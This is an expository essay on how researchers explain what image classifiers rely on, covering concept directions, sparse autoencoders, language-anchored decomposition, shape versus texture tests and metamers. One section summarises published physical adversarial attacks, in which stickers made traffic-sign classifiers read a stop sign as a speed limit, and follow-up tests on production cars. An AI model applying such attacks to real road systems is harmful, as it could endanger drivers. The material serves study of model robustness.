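The term with the maximum raises the stop-sign score when red and corners appear together. The $-h_1$ term makes red alone count slightly against a stop sign, as it might if the training pictures included many fire engines.

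The random pictures have average activations of (1, 1) and the red ones (5, 1), so the "red" direction is (1, 0). The user then tests photographs of four stop signs. Three are bright, with activations (5, 5), (4, 4) and (3, 5), and one has faded to pink, with activations (1, 4). For the three bright signs, $h_1 + h_2$ is above 6, so extra red raises the score at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. For the faded sign, the sum is below 6, and extra red lowers the score at a rate of 1. The TCAV score is 3/4 because extra red raises the score for three of the four signs.

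Now suppose most of the user's red pictures show road signs. Their average is (5, 4), and the "red" direction becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is partly a direction for corners. The derivative for the faded sign is now 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. It is positive for the other three as well, so the TCAV score rises to 1. The network hasn't changed, and the user would still report a result about "red". Kim and colleagues guard against accidental results by repeating the test with many sets of random pictures, but that wouldn't help here, because the problem is in the red pictures.

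According to Räz, Kim and colleagues separated simple concepts, such as colours, accurately in early layers, and separated more complex ones better in later layers. Räz's main reservation about the mathematics is that TCAV detects only information that a flat boundary can pick out.

A high TCAV score also doesn't mean that the network needed the concept. It counts photographs and ignores how much the score changed in each. If the red activation of the brightest sign in the example fell from 5 to 1, its stop-sign score would fall from 13 to 9. If the best rival category had a score of 6, the label would stay the same. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make this objection and propose erasing concepts instead. With a single concept direction of length 1, the smallest change that erases it is

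$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

which leaves activations with no component along $v$. The rest of the network then computes its scores from $h'$.

Some methods erase concepts in combinations to find the smallest sets that are enough to keep the label when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. Testing combinations helps when, for example, a stop sign's shape and lettering are each enough for the label, so erasing only one of them would not change it.

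Canizales and colleagues found that the concept "harbour" was enough for a classifier to keep the correct label "ship" on some images, and that "forest" was enough for some images of deer. These look like shortcuts, but the directions used to represent the concepts may not isolate them. Canizales and colleagues derived the directions from captions using CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image and a text match, and translated between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. Photographs of harbours tend to include ships, so a direction derived from captions about harbours may partly represent ships. Canizales and colleagues also warn that erasing one concept can in practice change the strength of others.

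### Directions found without labels

A user who tests for red and octagonal still learns nothing about grey posts. Matrix factorisation starts from the activations instead. A researcher stacks the activations for $n$ photographs, usually all from one category, into a matrix $A$ with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for a few patterns that rebuild the rows when added together in different amounts:

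$$A \approx UW^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern, $U$ holds the amounts, and neither matrix may contain negative numbers.

An invented case with three neurons shows what this can do. The photographs are a close-up of a stop sign's red face, a stop sign from behind, and a whole stop sign from the front:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&3&3\\4&5&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

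The neuron in the middle column would be hard to label because it is active in all three photographs, but the two patterns are simple. The close-up contains only (2, 1, 0), the view from behind contains only (0, 1, 1), and the whole sign contains both. The calculation returns these patterns as "factor 1" and "factor 2", and a person who looked at the photographs would probably call them "red paint" and "octagonal outline".

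ICE and CRAFT, which Fel helped to develop, are methods of this kind. A newer one, FACE, adds a penalty if the rebuilt activations would change the classifier's probabilities. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) objects that somebody has to name each factor afterwards and that the name may not fit the next image. In photographs of electric guitars, FACE's leading factor corresponded to a different region each time.

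Sparse autoencoders can find many more directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $f$ and then rebuilds them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training penalises both the error in $\hat{h}$ and the sum of the entries of $f$, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one image. Each entry has its own direction, a column of $W_d$. There can be far more directions than neurons, which helps if the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, sparse autoencoders have split the mixed responses of some neurons into parts that are easier to describe. However, the usual summary scores can make sparse autoencoders look better than they are. Researchers who trained them on language models found that these scores often don't show whether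 the directions reflect anything complex the model has learned, and recommended comparisons with networks whose weights are still random.

The direction a network uses to store a concept may also differ from the best direction for reading it. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activations for each unit of red and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of corners. To measure red without picking up corners, a researcher needs the direction (1, −0.75), because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But pushing the activations along (1, −0.75) would add red and remove corners. TCAV can make this mistake because it finds a direction that reads the concept well and then pushes along it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, search for the two directions separately, using the network's weights as a guide. In artificial data they recovered the true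 pairs of directions. On real networks their directions often scored substantially better for interpretability than those from matrix factorisation.

### Names first, directions afterwards

Akash and colleagues' method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts with concept names and then looks for directions in the classifier that correspond to them. The usual order is to find the directions first and name them afterward.

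For each category, a language model (GPT-4o mini) proposes 25 visual concepts of two or three words each, which can be parts, textures, shapes or surroundings. For "cat", the proposals might include "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers". The model is instructed not to use the category's name or obvious synonyms. A filter then removes vague words and near-duplicates.

CLIP then estimates where each concept is. A program lays a grid over the image, usually seven by seven, and draws a thin red circle around one spot at a time. CLIP measures how well each marked copy matches a phrase such as "a photo of pointy ears", and the 49 results form a rough map. (A red circle is perhaps not the ideal marker for a stop sign.)

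The maps for all the images together form a matrix $S$, with a row for each spot and a column for each name. Ordinary factorisation would learn both the amounts and the patterns. LAD takes $S$ as the amounts and learns only the patterns:

$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\bar{A} - SW^{\top}\|^2$$

where each row of $\bar{A}$ contains the classifier's activations at one spot. Each name therefore gets the pattern of activations that best fits its map. If a map matches nothing in the activations, its pattern comes out small and the concept more or less disappears. The classifier's weights stay the same throughout.

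For a new image, the program keeps the patterns fixed and calculates how much of each it needs to rebuild the activations. This step doesn't use CLIP. For a photograph of an electric guitar, the program lists concepts such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", each with a heat map and a percentage. The percentage is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations, not its contribution to the guitar score, so a concept could have a large share but little effect on the classifier's answer.

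Akash and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests to find out whether the classifier uses the concepts. Insertion adds the most important concepts back and measures how well the classifier's performance recovers, which shows whether they are sufficient. Deletion removes them and measures how far performance falls, which shows whether they are necessary. Higher scores are better on both tests. The main tests covered 500 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 364 kinds of scene from the Places365 collection.

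| Method | Names its concepts | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can pick up any direction that affects the answer, including directions nobody could interpret, while LAD is limited to its list of names. Lengthening the list raised LAD's deletion score on ImageNet to 0.953 with 50 names and 0.956 with 100, although few people would want 100 reasons for one classification. The ranking also depended on the classifier. FACE scored higher on deletion with ResNeXt-50 (0.961 to 0.867), while LAD scored higher with the much smaller MobileNetV3 (0.946 to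 0.781).

They also tested whether the language matters by letting the program learn the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP's maps. Insertion fell slightly to 0.942, while deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the names guide the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. That may be right, but the experiment changed two things, because the learned amounts were neither fixed in advance nor connected to any words. FACE also reached 0.939 without any language. A better control would keep the maps fixed but use the wrong names, such as explaining guitars with the concepts for bananas. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the names could not have raised it.

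LAD's results on medical images varied widely. On photographs of the retina, its deletion score was 0.954, well ahead of FACE's 0.863. On skin lesions it was only 0.418, though FACE and CRAFT did even worse. The named concepts were mostly on the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, so removing them left the texture inside the lesion, which the classifier could still use.

Akash and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a newer design that combines information from distant parts of an image. The insertion score was 0.98 and the deletion score was 0.02. The deletion score was partly due to the test itself, which doesn't alter the separate summary of the image that the network uses to compute its answer. But the maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile. It isn't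 obvious what the "cold blooded" map should have highlighted, since the trait isn't visible in a photograph.

### Cues that nobody would name

LAD gets its concept names from a language model trained on what people write, so they are the kind of thing people would say about a category. They can go beyond definitions, as with "crowd in the background" for "basketball" and "paramedics nearby" for "ambulance". A language model asked about stop signs might well propose "metal post", and LAD could then detect the shortcut with the grey post.

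OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a classifier that had learned to tell woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled it 45 percent of the time. Noodles aren't part of what makes something a wok, but people often mention them when talking about woks, so a search based on people's descriptions might find this cue. A photographer's watermark would be harder to find. If one photographer had taken most of the training pictures of stop signs, the watermark could be an excellent cue, but nobody would mention it when asked what a stop sign looks like.

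If a cue has no name on the list, LAD may fail to rebuild the activations the cue causes, or may rebuild them under another name. Suppose a classifier has one neuron for leaves and one for the watermark, and the watermark is next to a hedge. CLIP's map for "roadside plants" gives 1 at the hedge and 0.5 at the watermark, since there are some leaves nearby. The leaf neuron's activation is 4 at the hedge and 0 at the watermark, and the watermark neuron's is 0 at the hedge and 4 at the watermark. If "roadside plants" is the only name available, its best-fitting pattern is 3.2 for the leaf neuron and 1.6 for the watermark neuron. When LAD explains the image, it finds "roadside plants" half as strongly on the watermark as on the hedge, even though the leaf neuron's activation at the watermark is 0.

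If the classifier relies on the watermark, deleting the direction named "roadside plants" will lower the stop-sign score, and the explanation will pass the deletion test. Insertion and deletion test whether a direction affects the answer, not whether its name is right. With 25 names on the list, the watermark might be split among several of them and be even harder to notice. The obvious experiment is to train a classifier on pictures with a planted watermark and check which named directions respond to it.

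FACE would be more likely to give the watermark its own factor, because it can use any direction that affects the answer. Someone would then have to look at that factor's heat maps and recognise what they had in common.

### The cat and car neuron

Working out what a neuron represents can take years, even for one of the most closely studied neurons in any image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to mix unrelated things. It "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the theory that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons and are sometimes confused. This theory was one of the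 main reasons researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had looked again at the old pictures of cats and cars and spent a few seconds considering what single feature the neuron might detect. His answer, according to the extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

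The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says he has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different kinds of objects. He had studied the network for thousands of hours before he saw the V, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Irving Biederman had a similar experience with his picture of chicks.

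Cammarata now thinks that calling a neuron mixed is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He used to think of neurons as "human-shaped nouns", a phrase quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but people weren't looking for nouns like "V-shaped outline". Hyperdimensional supports his current view with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. Italy produces all four, but the neuron looks mixed until someone notices the connection.

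But the Italian neuron is also a reason to be careful, because a clever person can find something shared by almost any collection of things. The V shape is a more convincing explanation than most because it covers flames and pool tables, which were not in the original description, and because the neuron doesn't respond to rounded faces and shells. It is less clear how the cat legs fit. The explanation would be more convincing if someone who had never seen the neuron's activations drew new shapes, some with a V and some without, and correctly predicted its response to each.

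Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata seems to have partly conceded, since HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V in common. If the neuron responds more to a V with whiskers or headlights than to a plain V, then "V shape" is only part of the description. Lee Brooks and Samuel Hannah found that people's rules were incomplete in the same way, as "two legs" left out what the legs had to look like.

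Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because its effect depends on which other neurons are active. A V shape must count differently towards "cat" when there is also fur. Cammarata's larger claims concern language models, and thezvi considers the essay solid on that subject but overstated in some ways.

*Curve Detectors* describes an older disagreement among researchers about whether the features in a network track "articulable properties of images". If Cammarata is right, the V shape was such a property for years before anybody articulated it. It would also have been easy to mislabel. Network Dissection assigns labels only from a fixed list, so with a list of objects it would have labeled the V shape "cat" or "car". LAD might well have labeled it "pointy ears". TCAV could test for V shapes directly, but only once somebody had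 thought to collect pictures of them.

### Räz's argument about "airplane"

The philosopher Räz thinks mistakes like these are hard to rule out even in principle. In his view, a network needs certain abilities to have a concept, but not consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The methods pick out a concept by a limited set of examples, and many different meanings can fit the same examples.

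Räz points out that the neuron that matched airplanes may instead be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. In photographs of airfields the two are in the same place, so even perfect overlap can't show which one the neuron detects. He compares this with a problem about translation raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at rabbits won't settle which.

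Räz also borrows Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list may still be wrong if the true one isn't on it. If Network Dissection's labels include "airplane" but not "shiny tube with bars", it will label a neuron "airplane" whichever of the two the neuron detects. LAD has the same weakness because it has only 25 names. People who look at the images aren't limited to a fixed list, but they can misinterpret what they see, as researchers did for years when they took a V shape for cats and cars.

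The labels still have some value because researchers can test them. A researcher can check whether the neuron responds to a shiny tube with bars that isn't a plane, such as a water slide, or to a plane painted matt black. Each test rules out some meanings, though others always remain. Räz recommends combining methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. For example, TCAV depends on the user's choice of pictures, while feature visualisation uses a program to construct an image that makes a neuron as active as possible. If both methods support the label "airplane", it is more trustworthy, though still not certain. Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial images in which the parts and textures are already labelled.

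People's words have the same problem. A child who says "airplane" at all the right moments might, for all her listeners know, mean shiny tubes. But they can ask her whether a plane is still a plane with its wings off, and she can correct them if they have misunderstood her. An ordinary classifier can't correct anybody. The word "airplane" came from the people who labelled the regions, just as "pointy ears" came from GPT-4o mini and "V shape" from Cammarata. All of these are descriptions by outsiders, and the classifier would give the same scores if nobody had written them. (A classifier trained with a layer of named concepts is different, because it computes its answer from them.)

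The chick sexer Heimer Carlson could look at the psychologists' sketch and agree with it, but Cammarata can only show InceptionV1 more pictures and read its activations. That may be the better way to check a description, because Carlson could have been wrong about what he looked for.

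## Altered images that show what a classifier's category depends on

Researchers can also check a description of a classifier without reading its activations. For example, they can round off the corners of a stop sign in a picture and see whether the classifier's score falls. This test requires only the two pictures and the classifier's output, so it works even on a commercial system whose weights are private.

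A network mislabelled a photograph of an astronaut as "shovel". Thomas Serre, who developed CRAFT with Thomas Fel and others, discusses the case in Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images*. CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, dirt and the ski pants that people often wear to shovel snow. If CRAFT is right, the same astronaut on a clean floor should get a lower score for "shovel". But replacing the floor also changes the lighting and the edges around the boots, and either could affect the score. Many disputes about altered images concern whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

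### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known altered stop signs come from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". A program with full access to the classifier had worked out the pattern. To a passing driver, the stickers looked like graffiti or abstract art on an ordinary stop sign, which was still red and octagonal and read STOP.

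The researchers had built two classifiers. One covered 17 common American signs and labelled 91 percent of its test images correctly. The other used a German collection, with American stop signs swapped in, and got 95.7 percent right. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from several angles at distances of 5 to 40 feet. The first classifier labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in every image. They then mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the same label in 84.8 percent of the video frames they sampled. Without stickers, it had labelled the sign correctly every time. The second classifier, tested with a different set of stickers, gave "Speed Limit 80" in 80 percent of the laboratory images and 87.5 percent of the sampled frames.

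Serre thinks no person would mistake a stop sign with a few black stickers for a speed limit sign. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems right.

So red paint, eight sides and the word STOP were not enough to get the label "stop" from these classifiers, and another test showed that they weren't necessary either. Eykholt and colleagues printed a poster of an American Right Turn warning sign, which is a yellow diamond with no words, and altered only the arrow. The first classifier's top label was "stop" in 11 of 15 views, although it never gave that label a probability above 0.52.

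The researchers had cropped each image by hand before classification so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random crops, the first classifier gave the speed limit label 70 percent of the time on average. A self-driving car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, using a program called a detector. A reply from the same year stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did work on a detector. The experiment did not include a self-driving car, although Serre describes the stickers as fooling "a self-driving vehicle".

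### Cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether altered signs fooled four car models from popular brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. The team reproduced three published kinds of altered sign, including Eykholt's, and made each using two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' software. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations of car, sign and method in three drives across a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour.

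In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect. In the other two, the same car failed to detect the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers for signs tried on systems they were not designed for.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An altered sign has to go undetected during the whole approach to fool a car like that, because the car remembers a sign it has detected even briefly. But memory can't explain the stop-sign results, because the car that missed the stop sign had this kind of memory and the car that detected it every time did not. Their detectors probably account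 for that difference.

These tests also measured something different from the original ones. Wang counted a run as a success if the car failed to show the stop sign to the driver, whereas Eykholt's classifiers had labeled it a speed limit sign. Wang's results are good news about most of the cars, but they provide little evidence of what a car's category "stop sign" depends on.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

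Stickers designed by a program to cause a mistake can show that a description is wrong, but not which ordinary property the classifier was using instead. To show that, the edit has to change a property that a person could name.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape against texture. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the common design in which units repeat the same small calculation all over the image. The researchers used a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another, and made 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

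$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that fit the shape and $n_t$ the number that fit the texture.

Shape bias was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with the elephant's skin "Indian elephant", with a probability of 0.64. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, the network in which Cammarata found a detector for V shapes. So a network can contain units that respond to shape and still classify mostly by texture when shape and texture conflict.

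The preference for texture came largely from the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted these images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 percent.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the test itself produced some of the contrast that researchers had for years summed up as "people use shape, networks use texture". In the study, 88 people identified the shapes and textures in the original images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73) but poorly about the textures (0.29). A person who can't tell that the pattern on a bear is made of clocks will probably answer "bear" because the shape is all they can recognize.

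Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises anything. A network that gets 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20. According to Kim and colleagues, convolutional networks choosing among all their labels named the shape in only 4 percent of these images, on average, and the texture in 21 percent, which gives a shape bias of 16 percent. When the same networks could choose only from the test's categories, the figures for the same images were 20 and 30 percent, which gives a shape bias of 40 percent.

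Kim's team then made cleaner pictures that showed shapes and textures separately. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Because the new pictures contain no conflict between shape and texture, they measure how well a network recognises each cue alone, and may not show which cue it follows when both are present.

### Removing one cue at a time

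Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected tests that set cues against each other, because a conspicuous cue can determine a network's answer even if the network hardly needs it for ordinary photographs. They point out that the texture in Geirhos's images also covered the background, so there was much more texture than shape, and that it carried colours and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

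They instead weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into nine tiles and shuffled them. Using 36 tiles also broke up the parts of the object. A filter smoothed away texture while keeping most edges, and converting the pictures to grey removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that each kept.

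| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture but almost three quarters when the small tiles broke up the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. CLIP came closest to people on every edit except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. The results also varied by subject, with networks trained on medical images relying more on colour and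 those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the edits were not equally destructive. If shuffling 36 tiles removes more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog than the smoothing filter does, accuracy will fall further even in a network that relies on both cues equally. So they measured the damage separately. They described each image by a fixed set of simple measurements, unrelated to any of the networks, and calculated how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread inside each one. If that ratio is $J$, the damage done by an edit is

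$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

An edit that lowers $J$ from 4 to 3 has a damage of 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared edits with similar damage, removing texture reduced accuracy more than distorting shape did in all five of their convolutional networks, the opposite of Burgert's result.

Their objection is good, but they changed the edits as well as the comparison. They warped the pictures instead of shuffling tiles, and they removed texture with an ordinary blur, which also softens outlines. Burgert's measurements show that this kind of blur preserves about 66 percent of the shape information, while the smoothing filter preserves about 80 percent. Damaged shape may therefore explain some of the accuracy that Jiang's networks lost under "texture removal". Repeating the comparison at equal damage with Burgert's original edits would help settle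 whether it does.

The dispute doesn't matter much to someone judging an explanation, because on either account a standard network doesn't recognise a cat by its overall shape in the way the word "cat-shaped" suggests to a person. The basic ResNet-50 also lost several times as much accuracy as people did, whichever cue Burgert's team removed.

### Changing the question instead of the picture

An ordinary classifier takes only an image, so its use of shape and texture is fixed once training ends. A vision-language model that answers questions also takes text, which can change whether it answers by shape or by texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed Geirhos's images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture,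 53 to 74 percent matched the shape, which is well above the share for ResNet-50 and well below the share for people.

The researchers then asked specifically for the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for prompts that worked better. The proportion of shape answers from InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72 percent depending on the prompt, while how often it recognised one of the two cues hardly changed. Both cues must therefore have been available to the part of the model that produces the answer. But Gavrikov and colleagues also found that the three models whose answer probabilities they examined usually put nearly all of the probability on a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable option was not the other cue in 71 percent of cases.

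Similarly, in one of Geirhos's control experiments, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still answered with the shape about 70 percent of the time. They knew what the experimenter wanted but mostly couldn't do it, at least not at the speed the experiment required.

Any claim about what such a model's category depends on therefore holds only for a particular wording of the question. A model that relies on shape when asked "What is this?" may rely on texture when asked about the surface.

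### Backgrounds

Besides an object's shape and texture, a classifier can use what surrounds the object, as Serre's examples show. One network's concepts for a tench, a freshwater fish, included the face of a white man, because anglers like to post photographs of themselves holding their catch. The leading concept for "soccer ball" was the players.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured this kind of reliance by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. The measure was the gap in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own category and objects on random ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced this two-way comparison with a gradual scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted other objects whose categories were more or less closely related to the original one. To define "related", they used the final weights of ten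 classifiers. For categories $i$ and $j$ with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, the distance is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

averaged over the ten after putting them on a common scale. Two kinds of bird are close together, and a bird and a television are far apart.

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, and accuracy fell with distance in every one. It dropped by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most closely related backgrounds and the least related. The drop remained when they allowed for the size and position of the inserted object. CLIP followed the same pattern, even though it had come so close to people in Burgert's tests. But the pattern depends on how distance is measured, and they got a different curve when they used distances from a dictionary-like database of word meanings. Accuracy also rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes connected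 with people.

When the object was removed from the picture, six representative models still named it 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 categories. Their wrong guesses tended to be categories closely related to the right one. Most of the evidence came from the object itself, since the models lost only 12 to 16 points of accuracy when it appeared on a plain background. But the background also contributed, so for many pictures of a tench, an explanation that mentioned only its fins and tail would be incomplete.

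### Images that only the network recognises

The edits so far change something in a photograph that a person can name. Another test uses the network itself to find images that it treats as the same. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer can't tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look exactly like pure yellow light.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activations $h(x)$ that a photograph $x$ produced at one stage of a network. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels, step by step, to make this quantity as small as possible:

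$$\frac{\|h(x') - h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

where $x'$ is the adjusted image. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, and so does the label.

If the network discards only what people also treat as irrelevant, a person should be able to recognise the new image. People could recognise the images for early stages, because those stages keep nearly everything in the picture. For the last stages of ten visual networks, people were close to chance at choosing among 16 categories, while the networks recognised the new images as reliably as the original photographs. Many of these new images looked like noise.

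This is a problem for methods that read concepts from activations. Suppose a rule detects "octagonal" at a late stage and works on ordinary photographs. Given a close enough metamer of a stop sign, it would detect an octagon in an image that looks like static to everyone. The rule would be reading the activations correctly, but "octagonal" would not describe the picture.

Feather and colleagues found that the metamers people couldn't recognise were mostly unrecognisable to other networks too, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network rather than common to networks. Changes to training or design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Metamers that look like noise also don't occur among ordinary photographs of roads, so a network could depend on a stop sign's octagon in every photograph it is likely to get and still have metamers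 without one.

### Newer models

By 2026, some kinds of vision model no longer show a strong bias towards texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) again finds this bias in traditional convolutional networks, while models that can also generate images lean towards shape. The results vary considerably between objects. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks relied mostly on texture, and guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. Kim and colleagues, using their cleaner images, found a bias towards shape in all the versions they tested of two large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

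Training can bring a network's shape bias close to the human level. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) did this by training networks on images that imitate the development of human sight. Children aged four to six, the lowest-scoring human group, choose the shape 88 percent of the time.

A high shape bias doesn't solve the other problems, though. All 35 of Bersch's models, including recent designs, lost accuracy when objects appeared against unrelated backgrounds. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that models which answer questions about images often confuse an object's colour with that of its surroundings. Such a model might call a sign red because the barn behind it is red. These results come mainly from models that researchers can download and inspect internally. The commercial models in Gavrikov's study, GPT-4V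 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old.

### What a wrong label rules out

If a classifier labels even one stop sign with stickers on it "Speed Limit 45", that refutes the explanation that the classifier labels anything "stop sign" if it is a red octagon reading STOP. The octagon may still count towards the classifier's answer.

The toy classifier with three categories can show why. It gave an ordinary stop sign scores of 5 for "stop sign", 2 for "yield sign" and 1 for "speed limit". If stickers lower the first score to 3 and raise the last to 3.5, the probabilities become 0.33 for "stop sign" and 0.55 for "speed limit", so the label is wrong. If rounding off the corners of the stickered sign then lowered the stop-sign score from 3 to 1, its probability would drop to 0.06. This would show that the octagonal shape still affected the score, even though the stickers outweighed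 it. Eykholt's results were rather similar. From five feet away and slightly to one side, the probabilities were 0.39 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.30 for "stop", and "stop" was the second choice in 13 of the 15 views.

Bersch and colleagues found more direct evidence that the right concept can be present when the answer is wrong. They looked inside a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them into a single answer. In some of the errors, many patches matched the correct object, but the final answer was something else. Using the patches to reorder the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images the researchers had used to develop the method.

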